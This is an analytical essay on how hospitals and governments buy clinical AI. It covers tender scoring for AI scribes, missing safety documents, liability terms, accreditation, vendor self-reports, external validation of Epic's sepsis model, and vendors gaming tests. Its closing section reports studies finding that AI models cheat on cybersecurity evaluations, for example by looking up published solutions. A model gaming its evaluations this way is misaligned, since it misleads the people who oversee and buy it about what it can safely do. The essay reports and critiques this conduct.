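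All this took much longer than planned. The networks were supposed to agree contracts by November 2023, but the three that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025 the software was running in 43 of the 66 trusts. Some of the delay arose because each trust insisted on its own safety and data protection forms and refused those that another trust had used. Evans and colleagues describe the same problem more widely, based on a workshop of vendors, buyers and others. Buyers alter the national forms to match the level of risk they will accept, then keep the changes to themselves because they worry about looking like outliers. Vendors refuse to answer some questions because they consider the information commercially sensitive, and buyers suspect them of being evasive.

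Some of this repetition is useful, because the same product can work in one hospital's computer system and fail in another's. But if one trust thinks of a good safety question, the other 65 should hear about it. Evans and colleagues suggest that the framework could hold vendors' compliance documents centrally. It could also hold buyers' questions.

A national framework can also reach many patients. Evans and colleagues report that all 107 stroke centres in England adopted stroke-imaging AI after a national framework for it came with central funding. Any safety condition in that framework would have applied to all of them. Nobody yet knows whether the tenders for chest software led to the choice of safer products, because the study ended before most trusts had used the products on patients.

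### Twenty AI scribes in Ontario

Unlike the panels in the chest-scan tenders, buyers in Ontario had a test they could use, but they largely ignored it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors and other health professionals. Vendors that declared their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls, went on to a stage scored out of 530 points.

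| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including 10 points for bias controls | 130 | 89 |
| Security, including risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 43 |
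| Ease of use, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |

Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached 407, but one with no presence in Ontario needed every other point to reach 371.

To measure accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical evaluators read the scribes' notes. All 20 approved scribes had made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses, when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health from at least one of their two notes.

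Two recordings are far too few to rank 20 products. One unclear drug name could account for many of the twelve errors. But the test did show that the scribes made dangerous mistakes. Those mistakes could hardly affect which products were approved, because accuracy was worth only 4% of the points.

The vendors also produced their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that a vendor could have run a recording several times and picked the best note. A scribe that gets a note right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one good note in ten attempts. There is no evidence that any vendor did this, and the notes contained so many mistakes that most vendors probably did not try very hard to hide them.

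Other checks relied on the vendors' own claims. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certificate, and five supplied no assessment of threats or privacy risks. Vendors had to describe how they controlled bias but did not have to provide test results, so nobody knew whether the scribes performed worse with some accents.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough weight. That is hard to accept because vendors could meet the mandatory criteria by declaring that they met them. But the agency did agree to set minimum scores in future, which matters more than changing the weights. Even if accuracy had carried a quarter of the points, a vendor that scored zero on it could have earned 75% overall, above the 70% pass mark. The agency also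 agreed to require results from bias tests and to consider live demonstrations.

Doctors in Ontario can still buy a scribe that is not on the list. A stricter list would therefore protect patients only if doctors had a reason to buy from it, such as a subsidy or a lower price.

### Missing safety documents

English hospitals have a clearer rule about what to collect. They must get a safety case from the manufacturer under DCB0129 and produce their own under DCB0160. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 to find out how many products had both. The requests covered all digital health technology, not only AI.

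The organisations that could give a number reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the 147 of these organisations that gave enough detail, the median share of products that were fully assured, meaning that they had documents for both standards, was 25.6%. For 70.1% of the 8,536 deployments with complete data, the organisation had no safety case of either kind.

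Oskrochi and colleagues found that only 17.3% of deployments across all organisations were fully assured. This was lower than the median organisation's 25.6% because organisations with many products tended to have documents for a smaller share of them. Still, thirteen organisations said that all their products were fully assured, including one with 50 products.

The organisations gave several explanations. One said that the manufacturer's safety case was "not requested as part of the IT procurement process", because suppliers should provide it by default. Another had started its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Some counted only a handful of core systems as health IT, which may be why one trust reported three products and another 1,115. Others could not answer because they kept no central list of their software, and leaving them out may make the overall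 figures look better than they should.

The presence or absence of safety documents does not prove whether a product is safe. If a document is missing, the vendor may still have written a good safety case that nobody at the hospital asked for or filed, and a laboratory system that has run for 15 years may have had most of its faults repaired. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases that did exist, and they mention hospitals that barely adapted a template or copied another organisation's work. To show how much the documents protect patients, researchers would have to compare incidents in assured and unassured products.

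We also shouldn't be too reassured by a long record without complaints. Oskrochi and colleagues cite QRISK2, a heart disease risk calculator that gave wrong results in one company's software for seven years, affecting more than 260,000 people. A doctor who sees one slightly wrong score has no reason to suspect the software.

The missing documents show that the requirement had little force when hospitals bought products. About three quarters of the deployments had no manufacturer's safety case on file, although a manufacturer needs to write only one for each product and can give it to every customer. Some of these products are older than the standard. Vendors of the rest could usually have made the sale without a safety case.

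### Who pays and who keeps watch

A hospital that checks a product well before buying it still needs a contract that covers what happens afterwards. If an AI scribe leaves out an allergy and a patient is harmed, the patient will probably sue the hospital or the doctor. Whether the hospital can recover the money from the vendor depends largely on three contract terms. A warranty is the vendor's promise that the product will perform as described. An indemnity is the vendor's promise to cover the hospital's losses from certain claims. A cap limits how much the vendor can owe.

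Suppose a vendor charges $300,000 a year for an AI scribe and caps its liability at one year's fees. If a patient wins $2 million over an error in the scribe's notes, the hospital and its insurer pay at least $1.7 million of it, even when that error alone caused the harm. The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to prevent the worst errors, since a $2 million mistake costs it no more than a $300,000 one. Raising the cap would fix this, but the vendor would want a higher price, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before it paid. A high cap therefore protects the hospital much more when the vendor has enough insurance to cover it. Hospitals rarely publish their AI contracts, so it is hard to know how often they get such terms.

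Ontario protected Supply Ontario's standard contract by deducting points for each change that bidders for the scribe list requested. This criterion was worth more than twice as much as accuracy. Approved vendors averaged 47 out of 53 points on it, so most asked for few changes. A small clinic that signs a vendor's standard terms has no comparable way to resist them.

A contract for an AI scribe can also move responsibility to the doctor. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which deal with scribes directly. The documents tend to treat an AI-written note as a draft until a clinician has checked and approved it. They make this check the main safeguard, but do not define the support clinicians need to notice an invented or missing symptom. Atiku recommends protected time for checking. For the clinic in the previous section,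 which produced 40,000 notes a year, one minute per note would take about 670 hours a year.

If the doctor's signature makes every remaining error the doctor's fault, the vendor has less reason to reduce errors in the drafts. A contract can avoid this by keeping the doctor responsible for checking each note and making the vendor responsible for how often the drafts are wrong. For example, the clinic could check 400 random drafts every quarter and get part of its fee back if more than four contained a dangerous error. A scribe that makes dangerous errors in 0.5% of drafts would exceed that limit by chance in about 5% of quarters, while one that makes them in 3% of drafts would exceed it almost every time.

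The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would make it clearer who was responsible, but a hurried doctor can confirm a note without reading it.

Somebody also has to monitor whether a product gets worse. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States who had worked with AI or were interested in it. Most of their AI projects were not yet in full clinical use. The most common way to monitor a product was to manually compare its output on past cases with the radiologist's report. The radiologists complained that they had no dedicated time for this, that colleagues often failed to record the AI's errors, and that some vendors could not monitor their own products or explain how a hospital should do it.

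The comparison is also weak because it treats the radiologist's report as the truth. If the radiologist and the AI both miss a tumour, the case counts as a success. Checking patients' later diagnoses would catch some of these cases, but it takes longer and needs more data.

Views differed on who should be responsible. Some of the radiologists emphasised their own duty of care to patients, and others said they shared the responsibility with vendors, who have legal duties to monitor medical devices after sale. Both are needed, because the hospital knows what was really wrong with its patients, while the vendor knows when it changed the software and whether other hospitals have reported the same fault. A contract should therefore oblige the hospital to report errors and the vendor to pass on changes and faults found elsewhere. It should also settle who pays for the work. Chow and colleagues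 raise the possibility of compensating hospitals that put a lot of effort into gathering performance data for vendors. According to Evans and colleagues, the continuing cost of monitoring is poorly understood, so a hospital that doesn't budget for it may have a duty it can't afford to carry out.

### Certifying hospitals and vendors

American accreditors now offer recognition to hospitals that do all this well and credentials that vendors can show to hospitals.

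The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) lists its five areas as governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme, which certifies hospitals, does not validate or certify individual products.

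Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first to earn the Joint Commission's AI certification. The network says every AI tool is traced the way inspectors trace care during a hospital survey, according to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). If inspectors follow an AI scribe from its purchase to the notes in patients' charts, they could find out whether anyone tested it and what happened when it failed. This would improve on a survey in which hospitals describe their own testing. It would matter most for hospitals that do no testing, but they are also the least likely to volunteer for certification.

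URAC, another accreditor, started a scheme in September 2025 that is open to both companies that develop health AI and organisations that use it. The scheme assesses risk management, business management and performance monitoring, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. HIT Consultant reports that the first accreditations went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx. URAC's page for developers, *Health Care AI*, advertises faster entry to the market and help in meeting buyers' expectations, but it also carries a disclaimer that accreditation does not certify that an AI system is safe or effective.

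Like an ISO 42001 certificate, URAC accreditation therefore covers how a vendor manages its work, not whether its scribe records the right drug. A busy panel with six bids to review may treat the accreditation as proof of both. A certified hospital could also buy a product from an accredited vendor that no one has tested, if the hospital assumed that the accreditation covered testing.

Radiologists have gone further and begun to collect results. Chow and colleagues describe two American College of Radiology programmes. ARCH-AI recognises radiology departments and gives them guidelines for adopting AI safely. Assess-AI is a registry intended to monitor how imaging products perform across the United States. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists also has a voluntary registry, but when Chow and colleagues wrote, it recorded only where hospitals used AI, not how well it worked.

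A registry can reveal problems that no single hospital could detect. Suppose an update raises the share of lung nodules that a product misses from 5% to 8%. A hospital that sees 100 nodules a year would expect eight misses instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. Fifty such hospitals together would see about 400 misses instead of 250, far too large an increase to be chance. They could then take this evidence to the vendor, and a hospital choosing a new product could look up how each candidate had performed elsewhere. This requires hospitals to report their misses, so a buyer that wants the benefit should make sure its contract allows it to share them.

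## What vendors disclose about their own products

Registries that pool results from many hospitals are still rare, so most of what a buyer knows about an AI product comes from the vendor, which wants the sale. But economists have a well-known argument that vendors of good products will disclose the truth voluntarily, and that buyers can then infer the truth about the rest.

### Why silence should count against a vendor

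Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both argued in 1981 that when sellers can prove the quality of their products, all but the worst have a reason to disclose it. Suppose five vendors sell AI scribes that make 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 dangerous errors per 1,000 notes. Each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it, but doesn't have to. If all five stay silent, a hospital can only assume that each makes the average of 3 errors, so the best vendor gains by publishing its rate. The four still silent average 3.5, which gives the vendors with 2 and 3 errors a reason to publish too. The last two average 4.5, so the vendor with 4 errors also publishes, and the hospital can infer that the only silent vendor is the worst.

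Disclosure works only if buyers can verify vendors' claims. Otherwise, a vendor whose product makes 5 errors can claim it makes 1, and a hospital has no reason to believe any vendor's figure.

Vendors also have to gain more from disclosure than it costs them. Suppose each extra error per 1,000 notes reduces a vendor's income by $20,000, and proving an error rate costs $25,000. The two best vendors still publish their error rates. The third-best would gain only $20,000 by distinguishing itself from the two worse vendors, so all three stay silent.

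Finally, buyers have to be sceptical of vendors that disclose nothing. If the hospital keeps treating them as average, the vendors with 4 and 5 errors do better by staying silent.

### Thirty-nine completed forms

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, keeps a searchable registry of the AI FactSheets that vendors complete. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 of these forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers to the form's 23 open-ended questions from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information).

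Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms scored 3 on this. Twenty-two forms scored 1 on training data. One vendor, for example, said it had used "tens of thousands of images" without specifying which ones.

Of the 39 forms, 21 reported no performance results, though 18 of those named a metric, such as accuracy. The remaining 18 forms reported a result, but none described the test well enough to score 3. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", so a city would have to guess what the testers asked and who judged the answers. No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, so an outsider would have had trouble repeating any of the tests.

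Some vendors answered the performance question with business figures, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time it takes to write a report. Buyers would want this information, but the time saved doesn't indicate whether the reports are complete.

These vendors chose to take part in a coalition that promotes responsible purchasing, so other vendors may well disclose less. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement about what counts as specific, but more generous scoring would not change the fact that the vendors left out numbers.

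### Why vendors leave things out

Several vendors worried about who else would read their answers. One said that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone, including competitors, can use public-records law to obtain what a company tells a government. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors that build on another company's model often could not describe its training data, although the argument for disclosure assumes that vendors know the facts about their products. Some interviewees suggested letting vendors pick from a list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

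Secrecy and the supply chain are good reasons for some of the gaps, but they don't explain very well why 21 forms had no results. A vendor might reasonably keep its system prompt secret, and it can't publish training data it has never seen. But a competitor could learn very little from a failure rate about how to build the product, and a vendor can test its own chatbot without knowing how OpenAI trained the model inside it. The vendors may not have run a proper test, or they may have thought a real number would look worse than the words "high accuracy". Kuehnert and colleagues don't try to infer the vendors' intentions from the forms.

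The interviews show that vendors saw the FactSheet partly as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, which might be a customer's first introduction to the product. Some buyers encouraged this. A city finance specialist, for example, did not want technical detail and asked only how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether its answers are accurate, so a vendor that writes "high accuracy" can get the same listing as one that documents its error rate.

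Even vendors that publish figures can choose the most favourable ones. *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* (2023) describes workshops that the DRCF, a group of British regulators, held with 22 industry participants. Sanchez-Graells, in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, quotes its findings that some vendors accused competitors of choosing their most favourable metric to win contracts, and that buyers could not always tell which metric mattered. Without a standard metric, five scribe vendors could each appear to be the best by publishing a true figure for a different metric.

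### The form as a start

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms help start conversations between buyers and vendors. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the city can ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the product. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but sincere answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". In TechBetter's *New research*, a summary of the study, a co-author also values such forms because they set standards for transparency. But Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone. They suggest adding pilots, independent audits and ways for governments to share their experience of products.

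Vendors may well disclose more in a trusting conversation than in a hostile questionnaire. But that trust conflicts with the disclosure argument, which holds that vendors reveal bad news only because buyers assume the worst when information is missing. A city could do both by having a friendly conversation before the tender, then giving no points for a missing performance figure when it scores bids. This is harder for a small city with no AI specialist, which may not know what to ask and would then have only the questionnaire to rely on.

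### Epic's figures and outside checks

In health care, buyers can sometimes compare a vendor's figures with someone else's. The best-known example is Epic's sepsis model, which scores hospital patients so that staff can treat sepsis early. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so random scoring would get 50%.

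Epic's sepsis prediction model scored 63% when researchers tested it in 2021 on almost 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught only a third of the sepsis cases.

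Epic may have calculated its figure correctly. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted, since these were of little use. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), found that the model looked accurate partly because it drew on tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. A rule against false claims would not have helped a hospital here, because Epic's figure could be correct and still be a poor guide to how many patients the alerts would help.

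Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs between 82% and 92%. Epic had reported 83% to 86%, so this time the outside results supported the vendor. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But all four health systems had first tuned it on their own patients, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. The model still raised many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

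Epic's new version addressed some of the faults that outside researchers had found in the old one. The timing suggests that published outside tests can push a vendor to improve a product for all its customers, though Epic may have been planning these changes anyway. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

Patel and colleagues combined the outside tests of Epic's other models too.

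| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 76% to 83% | 65% |
| End-of-life care | 89% | 76% |
| Missed appointments | 77% | 62% |
| Unplanned readmission | 73% | 70% |
| Deterioration in hospital | 80% | 79% |

Epic's figure was higher every time, but only slightly for deterioration. Some of the gaps exist because outside researchers tested the models on unusual patients. One of the readmission tests covered cancer patients, and another covered people receiving antibiotics through a drip at home. Three Duke hospitals that tested ordinary inpatients got 72% to 76%, close to Epic's figure. Results also vary widely between hospitals, which the average doesn't show. The first sepsis model scored from 54% to 72% across nine hospitals in one study, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends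 on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A hospital that treats many cancer patients should therefore expect a lower score than the advertised one, even if the vendor is honest.

The result also depends on whether the tester scores the model once per patient or at each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version on 31,951 hospital stays, without tuning it first. The AUC was 86% using each patient's highest score, but 62% when checking throughout the stay whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The second method is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

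A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 85%, 89% and 94% for the same model and patients under three established definitions. A vendor that could choose both the definition and the counting method would have a wide range of true figures to advertise.

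### What radiology vendors have published

Epic's models attract outside tests because so many hospitals use them, but buyers of less common products may find no published evidence. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021) that 64 of 100 radiology AI products on the European market had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues repeated the count in a 2025 follow-up with the same title and found that 66% of 173 products on sale in March 2023 had at least one peer-reviewed paper.

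This is a large improvement, partly because products gained evidence as they spent more time on the market. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%. The figures imply that only about half of the 88 newer products had any evidence, so the first hospitals to buy a product often buy it before anyone has published a test of it.

A published paper also doesn't necessarily show that a product helps patients. Only 31% of the products had a study of anything beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as whether radiologists made better diagnoses with the product. Vendors were also involved in more than half of the newer papers. These studies can be sound, but vendors may have less reason to publish disappointing results.

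European law requires makers of these products to produce clinical evidence before selling them, but the regulators' files are not public. A vendor with no published paper may therefore have evidence that a hospital cannot see. The hospital can require bidders to submit that evidence, which should add little expense for a vendor that has already prepared it for a regulator.

### A hallucination rate in Texas

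The law may also deter vendors from making false claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is an output the model made up or got wrong. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*.

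The two sides settled in September 2024, and no court decided whether Pieces's figure was true. Pieces stood by the figure and denied any wrongdoing. The company said the settlement was not financial, according to Healthcare Dive.

This figure would have been hard to prove. By the rule of thumb from earlier, showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 summaries without a single severe hallucination. Checking each against the patient's record for five minutes would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced over 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough material, but a hospital should have asked who had read them and what counted as "severe".

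If Pieces advertises such a metric, the settlement requires it to explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor, Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable risks and about misuses that make errors more likely, according to HIPAA Journal. These duties last five years, though the state can end them after one. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, suggest that buyers can turn the settlement's terms into questions for other vendors.

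The case may make vendors more careful about precise claims, but it could also lead them to stop giving numbers. A vendor that writes "highly accurate" is much harder to prosecute than one that writes "fewer than 1 in 100,000". If the law punishes only false numbers and buyers do not mind missing ones, a vendor's safest choice is to give none.

### What a useful self-report contains

A buyer can specify exactly which number it wants and treat a missing answer as a failure. For an AI scribe, a hospital could ask how many notes per 1,000 list a wrong drug, give a wrong dose or omit an allergy. It should define each error and the counting method before any vendor answers, so that all the vendors' figures measure the same thing. A vendor may add other metrics, but the hospital should not accept them as substitutes.

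The vendor should also state which clinics the recordings behind the figure came from, when they were made, what kinds of patients and accents they include, which version of the scribe produced the notes, and whether any of the recordings were used to develop the product. A hospital in Miami could then see, for example, that the vendor had tested the scribe only on English-speaking patients in Ohio. The vendor need not publish the recordings themselves. Withholding them protects patients' privacy and makes it harder for vendors to tune their products to the test.

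A vendor representative should sign the report, and the contract should make its figures a warranty. Vendors in Ontario signed a statement that they had not edited their scribes' notes, but a signature deters little unless the vendor faces a penalty for a false statement. If a vendor could earn an extra $100,000 by reporting a false error rate, and the hospital has a 10% chance of discovering this, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If the chance is 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $200,000. Checking claims more often therefore lets a hospital rely on penalties that a small vendor could pay.

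An independent check can be much smaller than the vendor's test. Suppose the vendor reports 2 dangerous errors per 1,000 notes, and a tester paid by the hospital checks 500 new notes from the hospital's clinics. If the vendor's figure holds there, the tester should find about one error, and would find five or more by chance in fewer than one in 250 such checks. The vendor might still have reported its test honestly, since the hospital's patients may be harder to understand than those in the vendor's test recordings. A warranty should therefore distinguish between a false report, which deserves a penalty, and an accurate one that does not hold at this hospital, which gives the hospital a reason to demand a repair or buy a different scribe.

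## How vendors can pass a check without being safer

A penalty for false reports doesn't stop a vendor from passing a check with a true report and a product that is no safer. If a hospital tells bidders which 50 messages it will send their chatbots, a vendor can write good answers to those 50 and honestly report a perfect score, while its chatbot handles every other message as badly as before.

### Gaming, honest error and selective disclosure

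Gaming means improving a score or passing a check without making the product safer in the way the result should show. It differs from honest error, in which the vendor believes a wrong figure, and from selective disclosure, in which the vendor publishes only its flattering figures, as many did on their FactSheets. A hospital can deal with selective disclosure by naming the figure it wants, but a vendor that games the test will supply that figure.

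Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 with a table of scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the page and found that some scores had changed after publication. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. An older OpenAI model's listed score on a security benchmark doubled to 11.5%, which reflected a setting OpenAI does not sell.

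Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company re-runs a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a data company, gave a more innocent explanation. He said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the set-up and grading are still changing. Some of OpenAI's edits also raised a competitor's scores. Chen suggests that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published score. A hospital could put the same rule in its tender so that it doesn't have to guess at a vendor's motives.

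### Four ways to game a check

A vendor can tune its product to a test it knows. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect real improvement, since the site's questions come from ordinary users. A hospital needs improvements that carry over to new cases, so it wants a vendor to train its chatbot on many kinds of suicidal conversation rather than on the hospital's own test profiles.

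A vendor can also submit a special version of its product for testing. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena that was customised to appeal to human voters. This version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd, according to Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", but LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena changed its policies as a result, according to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025).

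Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Developers could choose which score to make public, which can raise the published score even if no version is better than the others. The sample clause for suicidal users allows two critical failures in 6,300 conversations, so a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. A vendor that could enter 27 such chatbots and report only the best result would have a 75% chance of at least one pass. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. With three entries, the chance falls to 14%. Several of these researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta that also enters models in the Arena.

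Certifying a narrow part of a product takes less work than certifying all of it. A vendor could have an assessor examine its chatbot's English symptom questionnaire and then advertise the chatbot as "certified". If patients also type free-text questions, some in Spanish, the assessor may have examined only a small part of what they use. The certificate would still be accurate, so a hospital has to compare its stated scope with the scope in the contract to find the gap.

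Finally, a vendor can change the product after the check, for example by switching to a cheaper model. Changing even one setting can matter a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how Astra did on unfamiliar puzzle games at different reasoning settings. With the foundation's standard software around the model, Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at a low one. With software that used OpenAI's own memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Puzzle games are a poor guide to triage, but a hospital that tests a chatbot in one configuration should write that configuration into the contract. Otherwise, the vendor could later lower the reasoning setting to get faster replies and make the chatbot less safe for patients, even without intending to game the check.

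### The eClinicalWorks case

The best-documented accusation of gaming in health software predates chatbots. eClinicalWorks, a Massachusetts company, was one of the largest American vendors of electronic health records. On 31 May 2017, the government announced that the company and some of its employees would pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit (HHS OIG, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, 2017).

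The case arose from a 2009 law under which the federal government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt certified record software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, a vendor seeking certification had to both declare that its product met the criteria and pass testing by an accredited independent body. Many hospitals require less than this of AI vendors today.

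Under one criterion, the software should have been able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes required for the test directly into its software. The software would then have passed the test without having that ability.

The government also alleged that the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log. In some situations, it allegedly did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or check for drug interactions. The government said it also failed to meet requirements for moving patients' data to another vendor's software, which would have made it harder for a dissatisfied customer to leave. Separately, the government alleged that the company had paid kickbacks to customers who promoted its product. These came to $392,000, according to Healthcare Dive.

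Recognising just 16 codes was enough to pass only because the company knew in advance which codes would be tested. If the tester had drawn codes at random from a list of 5,000, the software would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of recognising the first one. Choosing new codes for each test would have cost the certifying body almost nothing.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for federal money and keep part of what the government recovers. The government can also take over the case, as it did here. eClinicalWorks had not claimed the incentive payments itself. McDermott's *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions* explains that the company was accused of causing its customers to submit false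 claims, because they were claiming money for using software that should not have been certified.

The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for $154.92 million. A developer paid another $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million. A lawyer at Phillips & Cohen, which represents whistleblowers, told Healthcare Dive that the government had never before held a records vendor accountable for failing to meet federal safety and quality standards.

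The settlement also placed the company under outside supervision for five years. The company had to hire an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and report twice a year. It had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of those problems on its customer website. It also had to provide updated software for free and transfer data at no charge for customers who wanted to leave. These terms may have mattered more to patients than the money, which went to the government and the whistleblower.

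The claims against eClinicalWorks remain allegations, because the case was settled without a court deciding whether the company was liable. The settlement still shows that a vendor accused of gaming a certification test can end up paying a very large sum.

### Scores that overstate what AI can do

An AI product can itself cheat on a check, even if nobody at the developer intends it to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited how 22 models tackled 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but they passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating included finding a published solution. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A buyer who sees only the pass rate won't notice the cheating, so somebody has to read what the model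 did.

A score can also mislead when the test items are old. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score on a security benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the test was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new items may have been harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the model's familiarity with the old ones. But a buyer facing new problems should expect performance closer to the lower score.

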